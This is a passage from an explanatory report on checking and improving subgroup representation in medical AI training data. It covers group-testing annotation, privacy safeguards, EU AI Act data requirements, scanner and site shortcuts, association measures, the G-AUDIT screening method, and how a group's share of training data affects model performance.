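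Showing that a group has enough images is much easier than showing that it has too few. If the minimum is 50, an annotator can stop after seeing 50 women, but to prove that there are fewer than 50, the annotator has to rule out nearly every other image. Asking whether a batch of images contains any women helps most in this second case, because one "no" can rule out 50 images.

For *N* images, groups of up to *n* and a minimum of τ, Mousavi and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

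*N*/*n* + τ log *n*

The first term is the number of initial groups, and the second covers the repeated halving needed to find up to τ individual women. Any method that asks about at most *n* images at a time needs at least *N*/*n* questions to rule out a whole dataset, so the second term adds relatively few questions when the dataset is large.

The researchers tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The dataset had 1,522 photographs, 215 of them of women, and the minimum was 50. They ran the test three times with different quality checks, and three workers answered each question.

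| Quality check | Questions about groups | Questions about single images | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74 | 342 | 78% |
| Majority vote and a qualification test | 75 | 386 | 81% |
| Majority vote and a minimum worker rating | 71 | 284 | 75% |

Only 1.36% of the 660 individual answers were wrong, and none of the errors changed a result. The three tests cost $52.92 altogether, including the website's fees.

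Asking fewer questions does not necessarily reduce the workers' time. A worker can answer yes as soon as they see a woman, but has to check all 50 photographs before answering no. The researchers paid a fixed price per question (10 cents at first, later 5), so the savings would be smaller if workers charged by the hour.

The paper also gives an upper limit of 115 questions for this test, but this is not a true maximum because it is calculated with base-10 logarithms, while repeated halving requires base 2. For the 3,000 photographs with 20 women, the same calculation gives a limit of 145, but the method needed 221 questions, still far fewer than the nearly 3,000 needed to check the images one at a time.

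If several groups are rare, one question can cover all of them, such as whether any photograph shows someone who is Native American, Asian or Middle Eastern. If the groups together fall short of the minimum, each of them does too. If together they reach it, the algorithm has to test them separately, and combining them has saved no questions. For combinations of attributes, the method gives an exact count for any full combination that falls short. Pattern-Combiner, the bottom-up search described earlier, can use these counts.

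A precise classifier can reduce the number of questions further. Mousavi and colleagues used DeepFace to pick out the likely women, then asked annotators whether anyone in a group was not a woman. This cut the number of questions from 80 to 14 for the FERET photographs, but raised it from 51 to 97 for the UTKFace set with 200 women, where barely half of the classifier's choices were correct.

The method suits attributes that anyone can see in a photograph. It could check whether a collection of X-rays has enough lateral views, but not whether it has enough people from group C. A hospital may also be unable to show its patients' images to strangers.

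### The privacy cost of more attributes

Adding attributes to a dataset makes it easier to find gaps, but also easier to identify people. In the invented dataset, the 12 patients from group C at hospital 2 could belong to any of 40 combinations of sex, age band and period, so several may be the only patient with their combination. Someone who knew those facts about such a patient could find their record and learn whether they had the disease.

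One safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires every person to have the same combination of attributes as at least *k* − 1 others. If the developer added scanner model as a sixth attribute, the full combinations would average only about seven records each, so they could not all have ten. The developer could merge categories to make the groups larger, but merging the two oldest age bands would hide the shortage of people over 80.

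Publishing only a table of counts is safer than publishing individual records, but small counts can still reveal information. If all 12 patients from group C at hospital 2 had the disease, a table that included the diagnosis would disclose it for all of them. The publisher would have to hide other counts as well as the 12. Otherwise, anyone could work out the missing number by subtracting the 448 records from hospital 1 and the 40 from hospital 3 from group C's total of 500.

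Differential privacy, one of the methods Bogen lists, adds random noise to the published numbers to make it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data. Smaller values of its parameter ε give more privacy but add more noise. A pattern can specify or leave open each of the five attributes, so each patient in the invented dataset counts toward 32 patterns. So if the developer published all 1,440 pattern counts with ε = 1, the standard method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 45 to each. A true count of 12 could easily appear as 50 or as a negative number.

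A better approach is to add noise only to the counts for the 360 full combinations, then sum these to get counts for larger groups. Each patient belongs to just one full combination, so the noise on each count has a standard deviation of only about 1.4. The count for group C at hospital 2 is the sum of 40 of these counts, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 9. The developer could then be fairly confident that the true count was below 30, but would find it hard to distinguish a group with 25 records from one with 35.

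The developer can also limit access to the data. Bogen describes organisations that give demographic data to a separate team, delete it when it is no longer needed, or use secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records. Three hospitals could use this to find the total number of patients from group C without pooling their registers.

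Bogen warns that careless data collection can misrepresent people's identities and increase surveillance of groups that already face discrimination, but also argues that deferring too much to privacy can obstruct efforts to fight discrimination. Removing ethnic group from the invented dataset would protect the 500 patients in group C from one kind of exposure, but nobody could check whether the group had enough records.

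### What EU law requires and permits

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording together in an unofficial version called *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

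Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and, where relevant, reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Developers must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

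The article does not set a minimum number of records or explain how to measure representativeness. Its emphasis on intended purpose suggests comparing the data with the target population, but a dataset that matches the population could still include too few people from a small group to meet the requirement on bias. Several datasets can meet the standard together even if none meets it alone. Because the article also refers to the setting, developers have reason to check hospitals and equipment as well as demographics.

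These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postpones the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a company has lawfully put a system on the market by the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change.

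The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit Article 10 and several other articles where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and religion but not age or sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI. According to the regulation's introduction, the permission should be available before the high-risk duties begin, so that developers can prepare.

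The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
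- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

For the invented dataset, the developer would need this permission, or another legal basis, to collect patients' ethnic group for a bias check. Age, sex, hospital and period are not special categories of data, but ordinary data protection rules still apply. The permission covers only bias detection and correction, so it would not by itself allow the developer to train a model on patients' diagnoses.

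The first condition requires the developer to consider alternatives such as synthetic data. Synthetic data might help test the software used for a bias check, but it cannot show how many real patients belong to group C. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to hire outside annotators to label ethnicity. The deletion rule makes repeated checks harder, because the developer might have to collect the data again if new patients joined the dataset.

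### What to document

If an organisation has to delete individual attributes, the dataset's documentation may be the only lasting record of who was in it. In the STANDING Together recommendations, Alderman and colleagues ask curators of health datasets to explain where the data came from, which groups are present or missing, how they defined those groups, and what biases they know about. The 29 recommendations are in two parts, one on documenting datasets and one on using them. Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist, and they treat a lack of information about a dataset's limitations as another limitation.

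Useful documentation of ethnic group would distinguish patients' own answers from staff members' guesses and a classifier's predictions. It would also give the number of patients with no answer and explain whether nobody asked, the patient declined or the curators withheld the information for privacy. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients said they belonged to group C and 300 gave no answer. If the curators left out those 300, they would report a share of 4.1%. If they also published the number of missing answers, readers could work out that the true share was between 4% and 7%.

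## Why do acquisition site, equipment and date matter as well as demographics?

Dataset documentation usually describes the patients in more detail than the equipment. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) note in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that most public chest X-ray collections omit exposure settings and details of how software processed the images. The omission matters because a model learns from the image, and settings and processing can make two images of the same chest look quite different. If these differences correlate with disease rates, a model can use them to guess the diagnosis.

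### How place, equipment and date change a record

*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) lists the technical features that affect a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), including the X-ray tube, the detector, the radiation dose and the paddle that compresses the breast. The manufacturer's software then adjusts contrast and sharpness. Hospitals use different versions and settings of this software, so two machines of the same model can produce different-looking images, and an update can change the images from a single machine. These differences can matter medically because sharpening or blurring can make the edges of a harmless cyst and a tumour look more alike.

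These differences do not always affect a finished product. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from three mammography devices and found that its performance varied considerably between devices, though the examinations included only 130 cancers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports consistent results on UK images from three manufacturers. The program it tested detected 76.9% to 79.9% of cancers and correctly cleared 89.2% to 89.9% of healthy women.

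Hospitals also differ in their case mix, the kinds of illness their patients have. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compares chest X-ray samples from four centres. Pleural effusion was present in 4.3% of one centre's sample and 32.9% of another's.

Labels can also depend on where the data were collected. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from three US hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Curators had labelled the Indiana images by hand after reading the radiologists' reports, while rule-based software had labelled the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). For Mount Sinai, in New York, the researchers trained a program to label the images, using 405 hand-labelled reports. The "pneumonia" labels therefore came from three procedures,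 which probably had different error rates.

### Today's patients, yesterday's equipment

The best-known public chest X-ray collections are old. The Boston collection ends in 2016, and CheXpert, from Stanford, covers 2002 to 2017. Even if a developer selected images from either so that the share of each sex and ethnic group exactly matched today's patients, the selection would contain no images from scanners introduced since 2017 and no patients with COVID-19. Giving some records more weight would not help, because neither collection includes recent images.

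A dataset's release date can also be misleading about the age of its images. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) lists CBIS-DDSM as a 2017 release, but the dataset's images are scans of X-ray films from a collection that first appeared in 1996.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of them in the UK's breast screening programme. It found a range of software versions, processing settings and doses. It warns hospitals that an AI product's training images are likely to be older than their own and may come from differently configured machines. The audit relied on information stored in image files, so it did not measure how much these differences affect AI.

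A model can also pass a demographic check and still need adjustment when it goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services, which found no systematic differences between demographic groups. When the researchers then ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

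### How a hospital becomes a clue to the diagnosis

A shortcut is a feature that helps a model predict the label in its training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. The hospital where an image was taken can be a shortcut if that hospital's images are recognisable and its patients have an unusual rate of disease.

In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Differences in labelling may explain part of this gap, but Mount Sinai's patients were probably also sicker. About 80% of its images with a recorded type came from portable machines, which staff often use for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room.

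The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861 on test images from both hospital systems.

A model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Recognising which hospital system an image came from cannot help a model rank patients within that system. The model scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used to train it. Another model, trained to recognise the source, correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

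To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues then took 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and varied only the proportions with pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both, the model did about equally well at Indiana and on new images from the training hospitals. When the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the model's score on the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The number of patients from each system stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there had a pneumonia label.

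A processing error can create a shortcut too. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) describe one in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, which used 460 liver scans from three MRI scanners. Their software cropped 115 of the scans in the wrong place, so the crops contained no liver and most measurements from them were zero. At two of the scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), but none of the 22 affected patients at the third did.

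A model trained on the first two scanners could therefore learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the third scanner, its AUC was 0.171, far worse than guessing. When the training data included scans from all three scanners, the AUC on the third was 0.726, high enough to hide the error. After the researchers corrected the cropping, the two AUCs were 0.519 and 0.568, respectively.

### Measuring association

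Suppose a dataset has 500 X-rays from each of two hospitals, X and Y.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Hospital Y | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The dataset would pass a check for equal shares and a minimum count of 30, because the hospitals have equal allocations and each combination of hospital and label has at least 100 records. But someone who guessed "disease" for every patient at hospital X and "no disease" for every patient at hospital Y would be right 80% of the time without looking at an image. Such a statistical link between a sensitive attribute and the label is called an attribute-label association.

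Cramér's V measures the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares each count with the count expected if the two variables were unrelated, which is 250 for each combination here:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 4 × 150² / 250 = 360

V = √(χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1))) = √(360 / 1,000) = 0.6

Here *n* is the number of records and *k* is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller.

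Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute *A* and a label *Y*,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the Shannon entropy of the label and *H*(*Y*|*A*) is its average entropy within each subgroup. Half of all the patients are ill, which gives an entropy of 0.693. Within each hospital, the 80:20 split gives 0.500. The mutual information is therefore 0.193, so knowing the hospital removes about 28% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. If both hospitals had the same disease rate, V and the mutual information would be zero.

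Both measures can be small for a rare disease even if the shortcut is useful. With pneumonia rates of 9% and 1%, as in the experiment by Zech and colleagues, V is 0.18 and knowing the hospital removes about 10% of the uncertainty about who has pneumonia. Yet ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.71.

The same formulas can measure the association between two attributes, which is useful because an apparent effect of one may be due to the other. For example, if most X-rays of group C came from an old scanner, a low score for the group might be due to the scanner. In the invented dataset, V for ethnic group and hospital is only 0.09, despite the shortage of group C patients at hospital 2. A low V for the whole table therefore does not rule out a severe gap in one part of it.

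### Can a model tell which subgroup an image belongs to?

A model can use an association with an attribute only if the input contains information about that attribute. Subgroup separability is how accurately a classifier can predict subgroup membership from the input. Jones and Glocker measured it by training classifiers to recognise subgroups in medical images. The table gives the average AUC for each of their eleven dataset-attribute pairs.

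| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or older) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC (Boston) | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

The values range from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in the Boston X-rays. Jones and Glocker explain why this matters with the formula

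*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) *p*(*a*|*x*)

where *x* is the image, *y* the label and *a* the subgroup. If the image reveals the subgroup, *p*(*a*|*x*) is close to 1 for one subgroup and 0 for the rest, so a model can apply a different rule to each. If the image reveals nothing about the subgroup, every subgroup gets the same mixture of rules.

The mislabelling experiment described earlier found significant harm only on chest X-rays, possibly because the groups were easier to tell apart in those images. All six chest X-ray pairs had an AUC above 0.9, while the other five pairs were below 0.9. When a model cannot easily tell two groups apart, correct labels from one may compensate for errors in the other. But the type of image could also explain the difference.

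Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* by comparing subgroups within one mammography dataset. A classifier recognised the machine's manufacturer perfectly (AUC 1.00) but did no better than chance (0.50) for three randomly assigned groups.

They then trained models to detect dense breast tissue after mislabelling some of the dense images in one subgroup. When they did this to Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the data, the proportion of dense breasts detected on Fujifilm images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. It changed by less than one percentage point for the other two manufacturers. Mislabelling one of the random groups lowered its detection rate only from 91.6% to 91.0%. Because the manufacturers' images were separable, most of the damage was confined to one manufacturer's images and would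 barely change an average over the whole dataset.

### Predicting which dataset an X-ray came from

Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from: the Boston collection, CheXpert, PadChest (from Spain) or ChestX-ray14 (from NIH). They used only images taken with the X-rays passing from back to front, so the model could not use differences in view to identify the source. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model correctly identified 89.7% of the CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of the images from each of the other collections.

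The result does not show which features the model used. Rafferty and Rajan suggest differences in scanners, processing or text printed on the images. The collections also differ in patients' ages and illnesses, although the model is unlikely to have identified the source so accurately from these differences alone.

They also tested disease-detection models by age and sex on the three collections that recorded both. They trained and tested each model on a single collection. The table gives each group's AUC and share of the images.

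| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.1%; 0.597 | 31.8%; 0.851 | 6.3%; 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%; 0.883 | 56.3%; 0.938 | 31.1%; 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32.3%; 0.746 | 11.9%; 0.612 | 62.6%; 0.824 |
| Women | 34.4%; 0.798 | 45.4%; 0.901 | 52.9%; 0.913 |
| Men | 65.6%; 0.853 | 54.6%; 0.933 | 47.1%; 0.958 |

Rafferty and Rajan's conclusion that a model's performance on a group closely follows that group's share of the data fits CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, but not PadChest. Most PadChest patients were 65 or over, yet the model did better on people aged 40 to 64. It also did better on men, although women were a slight majority. These figures have no margins of error, and illnesses may be harder to detect in some groups than in others.

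Models can identify the source of a mammogram just as readily. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues processed images from three collections in the same way, and a model still identified the source of at least 98.8% of the images from each. One collection came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, where 149 of 5,997 women (2.5%, although the paper gives 1.29%) had suspicious findings. The other two collections had no normal screening examinations.

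The researchers added abnormal cases from these two collections to the Canadian training data, hoping to improve detection, but the AUC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. All the normal images were Canadian, so every image from another source was abnormal. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that this led the model to detect the source instead of the disease.

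That explanation is plausible but does not fit all their results. A model that relied on the source should have found the added collections' abnormal cases very easy to detect. But when the researchers included such cases in the test data, the AUC was only about 0.65. Adding the images clearly did harm, but the experiment does not establish why.

### Screening a dataset for possible shortcuts

G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, combines association and separability in one test. It scores each recorded attribute for utility (how much the attribute reveals about the label) and detectability (how well a model can predict the attribute from the input).

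1. **Collect the inputs.** The user supplies the records, their labels and a table of attributes, such as age, sex, hospital and year. The audit does not need a finished diagnostic model.
2. **Estimate utility.** This is the mutual information between attribute and label, rescaled and adjusted for chance, since an attribute with many categories can seem informative by luck.
3. **Estimate detectability.** The user divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one to predict the attribute, and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every record. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values.
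4. **Control for the label.** If a disease changes the image, a model could predict the hospital just by recognising the disease. The user therefore trains separate attribute models for ill and healthy patients. This step does not apply if the label depends on the input, because comparing only records with the same label could then create a false association.
5. **Rank the attributes.** The user plots utility against detectability. Attributes that score highly on both are the main suspects, and someone who knows the subject decides which are legitimate medical evidence.

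The method extends one for images that Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) presented in *Data AUDIT*. Their experiments show why the fourth step matters. They invented an attribute that was associated with cancer but had no effect on skin images. A model still predicted the attribute better than chance, by recognising cancer. Once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the attribute's detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

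Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, for the task of distinguishing malignant from benign conditions. They excluded images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
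| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three acquisition attributes ranked highest. The images' original height and width remained detectable even after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions, possibly because the original dimensions indicate which camera or clinic produced an image. In the earlier study, on the skin image collection HAM10000, data source also ranked as the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour and the presence of a ruler in the image.

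In 5,201 extracts from medical notes, labelled for language that might stigmatise patients, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of the three tasks. But specialty was associated with both race and sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore still treat demographic groups differently.

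The task for 34,386 intensive care records was to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement, such as the patient's temperature, was missing. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but patients who need a ventilator are often gravely ill, so this is hardly a flaw in the data.

An optional test estimates how much harm a shortcut could do. The user adds an artificial marker with the same utility as the real attribute to the records and trains a diagnostic model. The user then reverses the marker's connection with the disease in the test data and measures the fall in AUC. AUC fell by about 0.2 for the leading attributes in the skin images. This is an approximate worst case, and the real loss could be much smaller, because the test assumes a perfectly detectable marker and a complete reversal.

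A high score does not prove that a model uses the attribute. Pavlak and colleagues found that, among artificial markers with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more harm. But when Pritha and colleagues compared 13 sets of image features from real scanners, they found no significant relationship between how well each set identified the scanner and how well a model based on it worked on a new scanner. To find out whether a model relies on an attribute, the developer has to test the model itself, for example on data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

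A low utility score does not show that a group is well represented. If two hospitals have the same disease rate, the hospital attribute has zero utility, even if one hospital supplied only ten records. Similarly, the fact that skin colour has zero utility in ISIC 2019 does not mean that the collection has enough images of dark skin.

G-AUDIT can examine only attributes that someone has recorded. In the liver study, an audit of age, sex and scanner would not have identified the empty crops, because nobody knew about them. Pritha and colleagues found the error only after asking why the model did so badly on a scanner left out of its training data.

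## Does a group's share of the training data determine how well a model serves it?

A group's share of the training data often affects how well a model serves it, but does not determine the result. Experiments that vary the share have found large effects, negligible effects and, in a few cases, better results for a group missing from the training data.

Allocation sensitivity is how much a model's performance on a subgroup changes as the subgroup's share of the training set changes, with the set's total size held fixed. It differs from a performance gap between groups, since a model could do worse on women than on men at every mix of the sexes and still improve on women as their share rises.

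### Why a larger share should help

The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, produced a widely used heart disease risk score. Nearly all the original participants were white. Borza and colleagues recount that the score was inaccurate for other racial groups. When researchers kept the same risk factors but estimated their weights from more diverse cohorts, accuracy was similar across groups.

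Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a general formula for this kind of effect. It treats a group's error as the sum of three parts:

error<sub>g</sub> ≈ σ<sub>g</sub>² / *n*<sub>g</sub><sup>*a*</sup> + τ<sub>g</sub>² / *n*<sup>*b*</sup> + δ<sub>g</sub>

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training records from group *g*, and *n* is the total across all groups. The exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly error falls as records increase, and σ<sub>g</sub>, τ<sub>g</sub> and δ<sub>g</sub> are constants for the group.

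The first part is error from having too few records of the group. The second is error from having too few records overall, which data from any group can reduce. The third is error that no amount of similar data can remove, for example because the images do not contain enough information.

Suppose lung capacity falls with age at the same rate in men and women, but from different starting points. Records from both sexes help estimate the rate, while only women's records help estimate the women's starting point. The first part of the formula covers the starting point and the second covers the rate. If the groups did not differ in any way that mattered for the prediction, σ<sub>g</sub> would be zero and shares would make no difference. If the developer trained a separate model for each group, τ<sub>g</sub> would be zero, because other groups' records would not help.

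According to the formula, increasing a group's share reduces its error most when the share is small. With *a* = 1, raising the share from 5% to 10% halves the first part of the group's error, but raising it from 50% to 55% reduces that part by only 9%. The formula gives an unrealistic infinite error at a share of zero, so Rolf and colleagues apply it only above some minimum number of records.

### The allocation that minimises overall error

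A model's overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by their prevalence. If the size of the training set is fixed, only the first part of the formula depends on the allocation. The best allocation is the one at which swapping a record from one group for a record from another no longer reduces the average. If *q*<sub>g</sub> is a group's prevalence and *a* is the same for every group, the best allocation is

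*p*<sub>g</sub> = (*q*<sub>g</sub>σ<sub>g</sub>²)<sup>1/(*a*+1)</sup> / Σ (*q*σ²)<sup>1/(*a*+1)</sup>

where the sum is over all groups. Take a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with *a* = 1 and the same σ for both groups. The σ terms cancel, and the exponent of 1/2 is a square root:

*p* = √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 0.25

The minority should therefore supply 25% of the records, two and a half times its prevalence. The table compares this share with two other standards, showing only the first part of the error, in units of σ²/*n*.

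| Standard | Minority's share | Minority's error | Majority's error | Average for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Minimise average error | 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under these assumptions, matching the population does not lower the average error compared with equal shares, and it leaves the minority with five times as much of this error. The majority loses little at 25% because it still has plenty of records.

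Under the same assumptions, the best allocation for the invented X-ray dataset is about 49% from group A, 27% from B and 24% from C, which currently supplies only 5%. This change would roughly halve the average of the first part of the error.

The minority's best share depends heavily on the constants. If σ² were four times as large for the 10% minority as for the majority, meaning that the minority's own records mattered more, its best share would be 40%. If *a* were 0.2 instead of 1 and σ were equal for both groups, its best share would be only 14%.

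### Shares and numbers of records

In this formula, a group's share matters only because it determines how many records the group has when the total is fixed. Suppose the developer added 10,000 records from group A to the invented dataset. Group C's share would drop from 5% to 2.5%, but the group would still have 500 records. The formula predicts that the error for group C would stay the same or fall.

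The developer could also raise group C from 500 records to 1,500 in two ways. If *a* = 1, replacing 1,000 of group A's records with group C records would keep the total at 10,000 but raise the first part of group A's error by 14%. Adding 1,000 group C records would leave that part unchanged. Group C would benefit about equally either way. An experiment that fixes the size of the dataset therefore measures a trade-off between groups that a developer with money to collect more data may not face.

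Extra records can also make a model perform worse, which the formula does not allow for. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to detect malignant skin lesions on 16,965 images, of which 7,401 came from a single study called SONIC. On test images from the other studies, the AUC rose from 0.890 to 0.905 when they removed the SONIC images from the training data. Every SONIC lesion was benign, so the model may have learned to associate that study's appearance with a benign diagnosis.

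### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues varied the shares of two groups in the training data from 0% to 100% in five datasets. They kept the size of each training set fixed and repeated each test ten times.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (photographs) | Moves by air or land | Animals; vehicles | 10,000 |
| ISIC (skin images) | Malignant or benign | 55 and over; under 55 | 4,092 |
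| Goodreads (book reviews) | Rating from 1 to 5 | History; fantasy | 50,000 |
| Mooc (online courses) | Student earns a certificate | Less educated; more educated | 3,897 |
| Adult (census records) | Income above $50,000 | Women; men | 10,771 |

For the photographs, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. For the skin images, it rose sharply when people aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. In the other three datasets, extreme shares raised overall error less. Between the extremes, overall error changed little in all five datasets, although the errors for individual groups could still change considerably. A developer can therefore often change the balance between groups without raising overall error much.

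The researchers also tried giving the rarer group's records more weight during training. This helped most when a group was very scarce, but it helped less than choosing a good allocation. It had little effect on the census and course data and made the book-rating model worse.

The fitted curves followed the general trends, but some of the constants were very uncertain. The estimated error that more data cannot remove was practically zero for fantasy reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.72, and 0.41 for history reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The exponent *a* also differed between groups, which breaks an assumption of the allocation formula. Eight of the ten estimates of *a* were 0.21 or lower, so the 25% in the worked example is probably too high for many real tasks.

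This uncertainty matters when a developer plans data collection from a small pilot. Rolf and colleagues simulated such pilots with 2,500 reviews from each genre and used the fitted curves to choose the mix that would minimise the error of the worse-served group. On average, the chosen mix lowered that error more than equal shares or population shares did. But for a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten random pilots.

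### A nearly straight line in chest X-rays

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) found a more regular relationship between a group's share of the training data and performance in a different kind of model, the anomaly detector. It trains only on images of healthy people and gives a high score to any image that looks unlike them. If the training data include few women, the model may give healthy women high scores because their images are unfamiliar.

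The researchers used the Boston, Stanford and NIH chest X-ray collections. They varied each group's share of the training images from 0% to 100%, kept the total number of training images fixed, and tested the models on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients. Their main measure was the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient from the whole test population higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient from a given group.

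Performance on a subgroup rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. The average correlation was 0.979 for sex and 0.971 for age (people up to 31 versus those 61 and over). It was weaker for race, which the researchers could test only in the Boston data, at 0.682 overall and 0.398 for white patients alone. The researchers could predict performance at other shares to within about 0.006 on average by drawing a straight line between the results at 0% and 100%.

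A high correlation means that the points lie close to a line, but the line may not be steep. Increasing the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% raised the score for women by about 0.09. That is less than the gap between the sexes in the NIH model trained on equal shares, which scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Sex therefore had a predictable allocation sensitivity, but equal shares did not give equal results. Scores for men and women were closest with 70% women in the Stanford data, 80% in the Boston data and 100% in the NIH data.

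The effect of a group's share also depends on how performance is measured. When Meissen and colleagues calculated the ordinary AUC separately for each subgroup in the NIH data, it did not improve as the subgroup's share grew. If a group is unfamiliar to the model, the scores of its healthy and diseased members can rise together, which leaves their ranking within the group unchanged. The harm comes from applying one threshold to everyone, because more healthy people in the unfamiliar group then exceed it. A separate threshold for each group might remove some of this harm, but only if the clinic knows which group each patient belongs to.

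The straight line also differs from the curve that Rolf and colleagues proposed, which is steepest near zero. A developer cannot assume that either shape applies to a new task without testing it.

### When another group's records are more useful

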